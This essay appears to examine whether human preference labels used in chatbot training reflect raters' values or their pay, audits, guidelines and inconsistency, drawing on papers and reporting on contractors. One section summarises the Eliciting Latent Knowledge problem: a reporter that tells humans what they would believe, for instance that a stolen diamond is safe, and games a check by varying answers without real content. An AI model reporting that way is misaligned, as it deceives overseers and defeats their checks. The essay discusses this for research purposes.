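Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't reveal their values. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so a person's values and their exact opposites come out about equally simple. Some of the simplest descriptions are degenerate, such as the rater with no values and a fixed rule. A realistic description is longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each setting, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last argument is informal, and the paper presents its conclusion as a conjecture.

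This weakens the argument that the incentive account is right because it is simple, since a simple explanation can be badly wrong about what a rater wants. The theorem doesn't favour the rival account either, because inferring a rater's values directly from her labels also requires an assumption that the labels can't support.

Experiments on pay can't by themselves separate raters' motives from their values, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows what a person would do in every situation, including under every pay scheme. If a rater switches to choosing direct replies as soon as the audits stop, she may have preferred directness all along, or the end of the audits may have changed her mind about what a good reply is. The experiment reveals her values only if the audits don't affect which reply she thinks is better. That assumption is reasonable if the experiment lasts an afternoon,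 but doubtful if it lasts two years.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of knowing other people's values. People judge one another's motives every day and often agree, so they must share some beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. For example, most people would treat a rater's choice as better evidence of her values if she stood by it when she had nothing to gain. The dispute over rater incentives is therefore partly about which of these assumptions to accept.

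### Raters who try to steer the model

The raters considered so far care about their pay and effort. A rater might also care about how the finished model behaves and choose her labels to influence it. Whether she succeeds depends on how training combines labels from raters who disagree.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard reward learning combines raters' preferences as a Borda count does, ranking each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs of replies drawn uniformly at random. Voting theorists have long known that a Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences.

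For example, suppose five raters compare a direct reply, a hedged reply and a bare refusal. Three prefer the direct reply to the hedged one, two prefer the hedged one, and all five like the refusal least. If everyone is honest, the direct reply beats the hedged reply 60% of the time and the refusal every time, for an average of 80%. The hedged reply averages 70%. If the two who prefer the hedged reply pretend to like the refusal more than the direct reply, the direct reply's average falls to 60%. The hedged reply then comes first with 70%, even though three of the five raters prefer the direct reply.

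*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that raters can also manipulate methods designed for diverse preferences. One of its examples can be read as a choice between styles, where one rater cares only about directness and another only about warmth. A balanced reply scores ½ on both qualities, while a blunt reply scores ¾ on directness and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, a method that maximises their total satisfaction chooses the balanced reply, because its total is 1 and the blunt reply's is ¾. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes directness, the balanced reply's apparent total falls to ½ and the blunt reply's stays at ¾. The method then chooses the blunt reply, which raises her actual satisfaction from ½ to ¾.

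In the worst case, a single rater who misreports in this way can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. Preventing it completely is also costly. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable total satisfaction. They derive this from a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must in effect either let one rater decide or choose between two fixed options. (A method that uses chance can mix the two.)

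One way to limit the effect of exaggeration is to estimate each rater's values separately and take the median. If three raters give warmth weights of 1, 2 and 6, the mean is 3 and the median is 2. If the third rater exaggerates her weight to 60, the mean rises to 21 but the median stays at 2. Raters still have some incentive to misreport because the method estimates their weights from a limited number of choices, but this incentive shrinks as they label more comparisons. The guarantee requires that the model can adjust each quality independently, which may not be true if, say, warmer replies are usually less direct.

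Other papers change what gets counted or what raters gain from honesty. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that raters gain nothing by exaggerating if the method counts only which option each person favours on each question. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting raters' weights over time so that honest feedback earns them more influence or pay. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes that can elicit truthful opinions even without an answer key.

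Strategic labels give little support to the incentive account, because a rater who uses her labels to steer the model is acting on her values. Her labels exaggerate what she wants, but they still depend on it. She also needs to know something about how the training works, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how the system combines their answers. Organised groups of users who vote on a chatbot's answers seem more likely to label strategically than people paid to get through a queue.

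The Borda result also matters when everyone is honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. If including the information lowers satisfaction by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by ten units for the other 20%, average satisfaction rises by 1.2 units, but the answer with the information loses 80% of comparisons. A model can therefore depart from what its raters value on average without any rater responding to an incentive. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover that average, because comparisons don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

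Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Their examples include the rater's identity and lapses of rationality, and a rater's fear of an audit would also fit the definition. Hidden context does little harm if it adds the same kind of random noise to every reply, but it can change the ranking if it affects some replies more than others, as a habit of picking the longer reply does.

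An analyst can sometimes detect hidden context without knowing what it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. They used a public dataset in which raters judged half the pairs of replies by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half. On the combined data, with no record of which standard each rater had used, the figure fell to 53%. A similar drop in other data would suggest an unrecorded influence on the raters, which could be a pay scheme or an honest disagreement about values.

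### Predicting the rater or reporting what is so

Even if an analyst could separate raters' motives from their values, they would still need to determine what the model learned from the labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a security camera will show, and developers add a component, the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to judge correctly from the video.

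Two different reporters could pass this training. A direct translator puts what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

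The training data cannot distinguish the two reporters as long as people judge every training case correctly, because both then give the same answers and have the same loss. If people make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them.

Christiano and colleagues chose the diamond partly because its location is not philosophically contentious. The distinction applies to value judgments most easily when the target is raters' considered values. A language model that has learned from the writing of nurses, patients and ethicists may contain information about what people conclude about feeding tubes after long thought. It can also learn what a rater picks after twenty seconds. These two judgments will often agree, but when they differ, training on the rater's choices rewards the model for predicting what the rater picks.

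The example with careless raters shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose the better reply is shorter in half the pairs and longer in the other half. A reward model that uses both quality and length can predict the 56% and the 86% exactly, for an average loss of 0.55. One that uses only quality can do no better than predict 71% for every pair, for a loss of 0.60. Training therefore favours the model that has learned the careless raters' habit, although the quality-only model is closer to what careful raters value.

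A defender of preference training can answer that the reward model is meant to predict raters, and that the language model may still generalise from the good labels to good judgment. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate directly, since the system has already worked out what is going on. But they want a training method that works in every case they can imagine, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. They show that matching people's answers in training doesn't guarantee a direct translator, but they don't estimate how often real models turn out to be human simulators.

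It is also hard to design training that rules out the simulator. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its report, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the system's internal state. A human simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the many stories that fit the video. Its answers then change with the state without reporting anything about it. Similarly, a chatbot whose advice about a feeding tube changes with the details of the father's illness may be weighing those details, or it may only be switching between answers that a rater would find equally acceptable.

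## What raters are paid, told and penalised for

The mathematical models assume a known pay scheme, but companies rarely publish the terms their raters work under. Most of the evidence comes from leaked documents, contractors who spoke to reporters anonymously, and a survey that a trade union helped run.

### OpenAI's contractors in 2026

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes how hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. Cox saw the project's instruction guides, Slack channels and rating system. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies. One guide asks for accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The ratings are also meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic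 and less inclined to present itself as a person. For example, the chatbot may write "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like", according to Tech Times UK's summary of the 404 Media report, *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

Suppose a reply to the daughter in the feeding-tube case opens with the line the guide forbids and then gives good advice. A rater might find the line kind but still mark the reply down because of the guide. The label would then reflect OpenAI's view of what a chatbot may claim about itself.

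One reviewer reported earning more than $50 an hour for work they called "very rote", and complained that the rules keep changing and often clash. If, for example, one rule requires warmth and another penalises flattery, the guide doesn't settle the choice, so the rater has to decide for herself where warmth becomes flattery or guess what the person checking her work would say. Incentives can affect her choice most in cases like this.

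How much the fear of dismissal affects ratings depends on what gets raters dismissed. Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) draws on 404 Media's interviews with three more contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. One of them called using AI "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". If that is right, fear of losing her job gives a rater no strong reason to prefer a direct reply to a cautious one, or the reverse. This is one contractor's impression, though, and other projects may punish bad ratings more often.

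### Raters who hand the choice to a chatbot

Two of the three contractors told Cox that people had lost work for using AI. Mercor, a company that supplies contractors for such projects, said it immediately removes anyone it catches. An internal document tells contractors who review other people's work not to use detection software, which it calls unreliable, and not to reveal why they suspect someone. The reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and tasks finished very quickly.

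None of those signs shows whether the rater chose the better reply. A rater could let a chatbot choose, rewrite its critique in her own words, wait a few minutes before submitting, and have a fair chance of passing. Her pay would explain why she took the shortcut, but the label would reflect the chatbot's values. The developer would be training on AI feedback while believing it came from humans.

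Comparing raters' answers may not reveal that some of them are copying a chatbot's choices. Two raters who copy their choices from the same chatbot could agree almost every time, far more often than InstructGPT's raters did, so a company that rewards agreement might mistake them for its best raters.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they sometimes ignored the replies and chose at random, and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. Random choices only add noise. Picking the worst reply requires knowing which one is better, so those labels do depend on merit, but in reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for a person who reliably chooses what she likes least, and this contractor did so at times.

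The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were also rating, but added that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", according to the fuller quotation in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Arithmetic supports the doubt. If one rater in 300 always picks the worse reply and the rest pick the better one 80% of the time, the better reply's share falls from 80% to 79.7%. If a tenth of raters always picked the worse reply, it would fall to 72%. Nobody has published a count of how many raters do this.

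### Timers, unclear metrics and lost access to work

Other raters earn much less than $50 an hour. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. The median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for time waiting for tasks.

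The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, and their form, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, listed supporting "worker organizations working to build worker power" among its aims. People with grievances were probably more likely to fill it in. The sample also includes search raters, content moderators and technical writers, so its percentages can't be treated as estimates for people who compare chatbot replies. By contrast, respondents to OpenAI's anonymous survey of InstructGPT's raters mostly said they enjoyed the work and thought the pay fair, but only 19 of about 40 raters replied, and they were answering the company that had hired them.

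Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. The interviews are more useful than the percentages because they describe how particular incentives work. A worker at Telus, which supplies raters to Google, described getting five minutes' pay for each long video, however long the review took. Other Telus workers reported earning $14 an hour. At that rate, someone who takes ten minutes to review a video properly earns $7 an hour.

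A timer like this doesn't necessarily push raters toward the same kind of reply. One rater may choose the short reply because she can finish reading it, while another may choose the long one because its headings make it look thorough. These differences largely cancel out unless most hurried raters use the same shortcut.

One pay arrangement did favour a particular answer. A former worker for Outlier, another platform, described tasks in which raters had two hours to provoke an AI system into failing and earned nothing if they didn't succeed. A rater running out of time therefore had a reason to count a borderline reply as a failure. If such judgements reach the training data, they could teach a model to treat harmless replies as harmful. The worker complained only about the lost pay, and did not report counting borderline replies as failures.

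Time pressure can also change who rates which cases. A third of those surveyed about estimated times said they frequently skipped tasks every week because the time was too short. Skipping can leave long or difficult questions to people who are willing to rush them, even though it produces no false label itself.

Only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and 31% had been suspended at some point, mostly without pay. A penalty that raters don't understand is unlikely to explain a specific value judgment, since a rater who doesn't know what triggers a suspension can't choose replies to avoid one. She may still guess at the rule and act on her guess.

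Raters who know their reviewers can better predict which answers will score well. A former Outlier worker with business expertise described being marked down by a reviewer who had none. Appeals took effort, so managers advised workers to raise their average by completing more tasks. The worker also complained that the company treated subjective projects as objective. In those conditions, a rater protects her score by predicting what a less informed reviewer will think. On a question about end-of-life care, this could lead her to favour a conventional answer over a carefully considered one.

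Workers can describe timers, pay and suspensions reliably because they deal with them every day. They are also credible when they say that rushing made them less accurate. But they can't know how many labels would have been different without the timer, and they seldom learn whether a model was trained on their labels.

Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that in December 2024 Google told GlobalLogic, which employs raters for its Gemini models, that raters should stop skipping prompts outside their expertise. They should instead rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help the company measure how well its systems work. If so, a bad rating may distort Google's assessment of Gemini without training the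 model, though it could still influence which version Google releases.

A written instruction like this rule can also lead raters to make surface-level judgments, even without a pay incentive. A rater who knows nothing about tube feeding can still compare the tone and layout of two replies. If the developer keeps her score and drops her note, a judgment about layout enters the data as a judgment about medical advice.

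Some employers recommend that raters ask an AI model for answers, a shortcut for which OpenAI's contractors lose their jobs. Andrew Lauzon, a senior GlobalLogic rater quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, recalled that when raters didn't know something, their managers told them to ask Gemini and be done in five minutes, which means Gemini's answers could influence the ratings of Gemini.

### What the written guidelines reward

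In 2022, OpenAI published part of its instructions to InstructGPT's raters. Raters scored each reply from 1 to 7 and then ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. For the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks.

The evaluation guidelines let raters prefer a reply that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in "high stakes" areas such as medical advice or therapy. In the feeding-tube case, a rater following the training instructions could reasonably choose Reply A because it answers the daughter's question. Under the evaluation guidelines, she might choose Reply B if she thought a direct verdict could do harm, so her label would depend on OpenAI's priorities even if her wage stayed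 the same.

The guidelines told raters to use their best judgment on difficult tradeoffs, and suggested they ask themselves which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Answering that question encourages raters to draw on their own values, but it also has them imagine a commercial service rather than, say, a friend or a nurse.

OpenAI had already influenced those values by choosing whom to hire. It tested candidates and looked for those who agreed with its researchers, with a loose cutoff of 75% agreement both on flagging sensitive text and on ranking replies. Hiring people who already agree with a company can affect the data in much the same way as paying people to agree. But the debunking argument applies differently, because raters selected this way may sincerely believe every label they give. The screened raters didn't agree with one another unusually often, however.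 A separate group of raters who hadn't taken the test agreed with one another about 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened group.

A timer rewards speed and a rule against AI use rewards work that looks human, but any effect either has on a model's values is unintended. Developers use audits against guidelines like OpenAI's to pass on their own values. If a chatbot is cautious because OpenAI's guidelines required it, someone who objects to that caution disagrees with OpenAI's values, and paying raters more would not address the objection.

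### Users who vote for nothing

Developers also learn from users, who are not paid for their feedback. Nobody audits a user's thumbs-up, and she can take as long as she likes over it. She also knows what she meant by her question, which a paid rater has to infer from the text. If pay were the main distortion in preference data, users' votes should be a more accurate guide to what people value.

Users' votes have their own distortion, because the voter is often the person the reply flatters. WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026) describes a study in *Science* that tested 11 leading AI systems and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In the same study, about 2,400 people discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot, and those who talked to an over-affirming one came away more convinced that they were right. People trusted and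 preferred AI that justified their convictions. OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it ran into a related problem when it gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

A paid rater may label flattering replies better than an unpaid user would. She gets no comfort from flattery meant for someone else, and under Project Lily's guidelines she has to mark it down. An incentive to follow the company's standard can therefore correct a bias towards flattery that unpaid users have.

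Rater feedback can correct only what the rater can recognise. In the *Science* study, making the chatbot's delivery more neutral while keeping the content the same did not change the results, so the harm came from what the chatbot told people about their actions. A rater can easily spot gushing praise, but she will find it much harder to tell whether a calm reply supporting the daughter's decision is flattery or good advice, because she sees one conversation and doesn't know whether the chatbot would have supported the sister just as readily.

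## Tests of whether raters' answers express stable preferences

Showing a rater the same pair of replies twice is a more direct test than contractors' testimony. If she picks Reply A on Monday and Reply B on Thursday, at least one of those labels did not express a settled preference.

Consistent answers don't rule out incentives as an explanation, because a rater who follows a fixed rule to satisfy an auditor will also answer consistently. To show that incentives change labels, an experimenter has to vary the incentives and compare the resulting labels.

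### People who answer without an opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, correlated surprisingly weakly. Many respondents seemed to have answered almost at random. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to preference data, explain that people give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Even well-informed people do this on questions they have never considered. Adding a "don't know" option to surveys changes the results dramatically. Similarly, a rater who has never thought about tube feeding will still choose an answer if the form requires one.

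The paper separates non-attitudes from three other kinds of response. A rater constructs a preference when she assembles it on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A measurement artefact arises when the task fails, for example because she misreads the scale. A genuine preference stays the same when the day or the wording changes, although it may be only partly formed.

Researchers can test whether a rater's answers are stable by repeating an item later, rewording it, swapping the order of the replies, or asking several questions about the same value. None of these checks would catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

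### The same rater on different days

PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100, happens to contain some exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one rater gave the same reply from the same model two scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by hand:

| Type of response | Cases | Example of one rater's scores for the same reply |
|---|---|---|
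| Non-attitude | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite answer to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's question |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 63 and 85 for agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person |

The table covers only inconsistent ratings, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. It also offers limited evidence about values, because only four of the 44 cases had ethical or political content and because of how the researchers sorted the cases. They called a response a non-attitude when they couldn't think of any reason to prefer a higher or lower score, which mostly meant greetings and plain facts. Under that rule, hardly anyone could have a non-attitude about a politician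 or a feeding tube, even though Converse found non-attitudes on political issues.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of pairs with similar prompts. This probably overstates how inconsistent raters are, because many of those pairs contain different replies, and a rater who gives a worse reply a lower score is not being inconsistent. In the main analysis, only 65 of the 136 conflicting pairs had identical replies.

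*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is closer to ordinary preference training because its participants chose between two replies. Ten of them returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. They were less consistent when they had originally called one reply only slightly better, so the researchers tested their models only on the clearer preferences.

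Leaving ties aside, a 68% repeat rate could come from people with weak preferences who pick their favourite 80% of the time, or from people who have firm views on 36% of the comparisons and, having no real attitude on the rest, choose at random. The strength of the original preference does help to separate reliable labels from unreliable ones, but developers lose that information when they reduce a five-point answer to a binary one.

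Inattention is probably not the whole explanation. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, depending on whether they were rating overall similarity, form or meaning. Matching the exact score is a stricter standard than choosing the same side again, but they met it about as often or more often. People may describe responses more consistently than they choose between them, although both samples are very small.

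### Harm ratings and majority verdicts

PluriHarms, the second dataset in Ghafouri and colleagues' paper, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, again out of 100. The researchers picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help tampering with a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

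The rewording may have changed the meaning. The second request used the phrase "maximize reactor power output", which could sound like ordinary engineering, and its average score was 15 points lower. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Only 5% of raters scored two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives more than 30 points apart. The result is evidence that wording affects scores, mostly on technical requests that raters may not have fully understood.

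To measure inconsistency across the dataset, the paper groups prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. It then divides the variation in a rater's scores within a theme by the variation across random sets of her scores. A ratio of 1 means the theme made no difference to her scores. Most raters had ratios below 1, so their answers were not arbitrary.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. According to the paper's summary, removing highly inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points and flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts. But 13.2 points is the gap between the halves, so dropping one half would shift the overall mean by only about 6.6 points if both rated equally often.

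The 18.6% may also be too high. In simulated panels of five raters, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. If the dataset has about 150 prompts, the 18.6% combines both counts, and removing the less consistent raters would change only about 11% of verdicts.

Even 11% would matter, because real panels are often this small. If 60% of all raters consider a prompt harmful, a majority of a random panel of five will consider it harmless 32% of the time. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes research on testing models, which found that three to five raters per example were often too few and that capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten.

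Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes the data towards leniency. Their result could be read differently, because their ratio counts any variation within a theme as inconsistency. In one PluriHarms question, someone asks about household items people use for self-injury and explains that they want to avoid the risks. A similar question omits that explanation. A rater who gives both questions 90 looks consistent, while one who gives them 30 and 90 looks inconsistent, though she may have judged each on its merits. Filtering out raters like her would make the majority stricter by removing some people's values.

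Neither reading strongly supports the incentive account, because the analysis doesn't compare raters under different pay or audits. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies either, since Ghafouri and colleagues report that they persisted among people who passed attention checks. Demographic, political and psychological measures predicted almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by screening out a particular kind of person.

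### What a preference formed on the spot can reveal

A constructed preference can still be informative. Suppose a rater compares the two replies about the feeding tube several times. She picks Reply A when she remembers how clearly her grandmother stated her own wishes, and Reply B when she thinks about how little a chatbot knows about the family. Both considerations are relevant, and if she picks A 75% of the time, that is some evidence of how she weighs them.

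Economists call this a random utility model, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such weak preferences can be defensible. Pooling raters' answers also helps. If 11 raters would all favour the same reply across all those occasions, and each independently has a 75% chance of picking it on any one occasion, the majority will pick it about 97% of the time.

The defence fails for non-attitudes, because repeated labels can't reveal a view the rater doesn't have. It is also weaker when the interface biases all raters in the same direction. If every rater sees Reply B first and tends to favour whichever reply comes first, extra labels make the estimate more precise but don't correct the bias.

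### Scores, rankings and anchors

The feedback format can change a rater's verdict. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human judgments on 500 pairs of responses in two formats. In one, people scored each response separately from 1 to 7. In the other, they chose the better response or called the two equal. The verdicts from the two formats differed 59% of the time.

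Most of these conflicts were mild. In 45% of all comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14% of comparisons, or about a third of those in which both produced a winner. Some of the conflict was probably due to disagreement between annotators, since a fourth annotator's ranking agreed with the combined verdict of three others only 63% of the time.

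The conflicting pairs tended to be closer in quality, like the "slightly better" choices that people often failed to repeat in the 2026 retest. When two responses are close, whether people rank or score them may determine which attributes get more weight. In one example, people who ranked the responses preferred a dense one to one they found dull, while people who scored them separately penalised the dense one for not following the instructions.

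The format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its rankings, then used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people ranked the selected responses against a reference model's, the ranking-trained reward model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people scored the responses instead, the improvements were about 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who trained on rankings would therefore have seen a larger benefit by testing with rankings than with scores.

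A reference point, or anchor, on the screen can have a similar effect. In one comparison in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), participants who saw an anchor rated chatbot responses 69 on average, compared with 61 for those who saw none. Among participants in one set-up who took longer than average, the gap was wider: 72 with the anchor and 40 without. Haste therefore doesn't seem to explain the effect, although participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have differed in other ways.

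### Golden questions as a test of attention

Companies can use golden questions to catch careless raters. These are comparisons with known answers, mixed into the ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a contract that pays a bonus to raters who pass a test built from such questions.

If a rater's level of care were fixed, making a test longer would quickly make it almost infallible. Suppose she answers 80% of golden questions correctly and the pass mark is 70%. She has about a 0.6% chance of failing a 100-question test through bad luck, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing one with 400 questions.

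But a rater who knows that the test has become more precise can reduce her effort until she is just above the pass mark, where luck still affects the result. The company can raise the pass mark to maintain the effort it wants, but this also keeps her close to the mark. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only at the rate 1/√(n log n), the same rate as the company's shortfall under a single bonus, and that no contract of this kind can guarantee a faster one. At this rate, going from 100 questions to 400 cuts the variance by a factor of about 2.3.

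The paper also reports an experiment with real money. Ninety people on the recruitment site Prolific each picked the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both golden questions right. For half the participants, these questions looked like all the others. For the rest, they carried an instruction such as "Please select Response 1".

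People who got both disguised questions right chose the expected response on 92% of the other seven pairs, against 81% for those who missed at least one. For the obvious questions, the figures were 90% and 83%. The disguised questions therefore separated careful from careless raters somewhat better, but the advantage was less than a third of a pair per person. Since all 90 people had the same pay and bonus, the experiment is evidence about inattention and can't show whether the bonus changed anyone's choices.

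Like expert checks, golden questions are a poor test of a rater's care when opinion is divided, so they don't suit most contested value judgments, including the feeding-tube case. Liu and colleagues find clear cases by taking the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. This is practical, but it pays raters a bonus for agreeing with a model of earlier raters. That hardly matters for questions about smuggling weapons, but if the earlier raters shared a prejudice, the bonus would help pass it on.

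### Experiments on pay and time limits

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied raters' pay, bonuses or time limits and measured how their preferences between model responses changed. This is a serious gap in the case both for and against the incentive account. The closest experiments used other kinds of labelling.

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) randomly assigned 307 people to label images using clear rules, incomplete rules or vague standards. Some people in each group could also earn £3 for accuracy in addition to a £4.50 base payment. The bonus raised accuracy by 3%, while clear rules raised it by 14% compared with vague standards. People who had both clear rules and the bonus were the most accurate, at about 87%, but also the slowest. If instructions also matter more than pay for preference labels, a developer's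 guidelines may influence a model's values more than raters' pay does.

An older experiment, *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu, 2016), used a more subjective task, asking 1,135 workers to name the main emotion in tweets. Everyone could earn the same 10-cent bonus, but each worker saw one of six descriptions of how to qualify for it. The description made no significant difference on easy tweets, but it changed how often workers agreed with one another on sarcastic or confusing ones. Agreement was highest when the bonus went to answers that matched other workers' and were "at the same time novel", and lowest when it only rewarded extra effort.

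This is the best experimental support for the weak form of the incentive account, because changing what the bonus rewarded changed workers' subjective labels on the difficult cases. It is unclear what the workers did differently. Madjiheurem and colleagues counted a label as correct if enough other workers had chosen it, so workers may have read the tweets more carefully or become better at guessing the common answer.

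An experiment on preference labels would be feasible. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) describes how to prevent workers from choosing the better-paid version of a job. The researchers recruited everyone through the same task, then randomly assigned them to different payments for comparing images. One group received $1.50. Another accepted the job for 50 cents and only then learned of an extra dollar, and a third could earn the extra dollar only by labelling 80% of the image pairs correctly. The same design could be applied to chatbot replies to separate the effect of higher pay from the effect of having to satisfy a checker.

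### Raters under strain

Working conditions might also change what raters like. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The paper offers a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data from raters. Most of the evidence it cites about strain comes from content moderation.

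Its arithmetic shows why a small shift could matter. If raters make 20% of their comparisons under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting reply by 15 points, that reply's overall share of choices rises by 3 points. From an even split, this adds 0.12 to the reward gap. With the weak penalty used in an earlier example (β = 0.1), the trained model's odds of giving the comforting reply would more than triple.

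Hiring more raters wouldn't remove the shift if they all worked under the same conditions. Shared conditions would also correlate their answers, so each additional rater would add less information. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

The most direct prediction is that the more distressing content a rater sees, the more she will like validating replies. Only companies with records of each rater's work can check this. Outsiders could test whether chatbots are especially validating in conversations about crisis or loneliness, but a developer might have designed them that way. Even if the prediction about raters proved correct, it wouldn't by itself support the incentive account, because strain could influence raters without anyone rewarding one answer over another.

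### Who the raters are

People who do the same task for the same pay still disagree, and some of their disagreement follows their politics and attitudes, which shared incentives can't explain by themselves. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) asked 109 workers to identify misogynistic hate speech in tweets. The workers' political leanings, personality traits and sexist attitudes affected how many tweets they flagged and how often they agreed with experts.

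Demographic groups explain only a small part of such variation. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined labels of sexism in tweets and attributed 92% of the variance to differences between the tweets, and the remaining 8% to demographics and unexplained error combined. A group can still differ sharply from the others without adding much to the total variance. For example, labellers from Africa had 0.06 times the odds of calling a tweet sexist as the comparison group.

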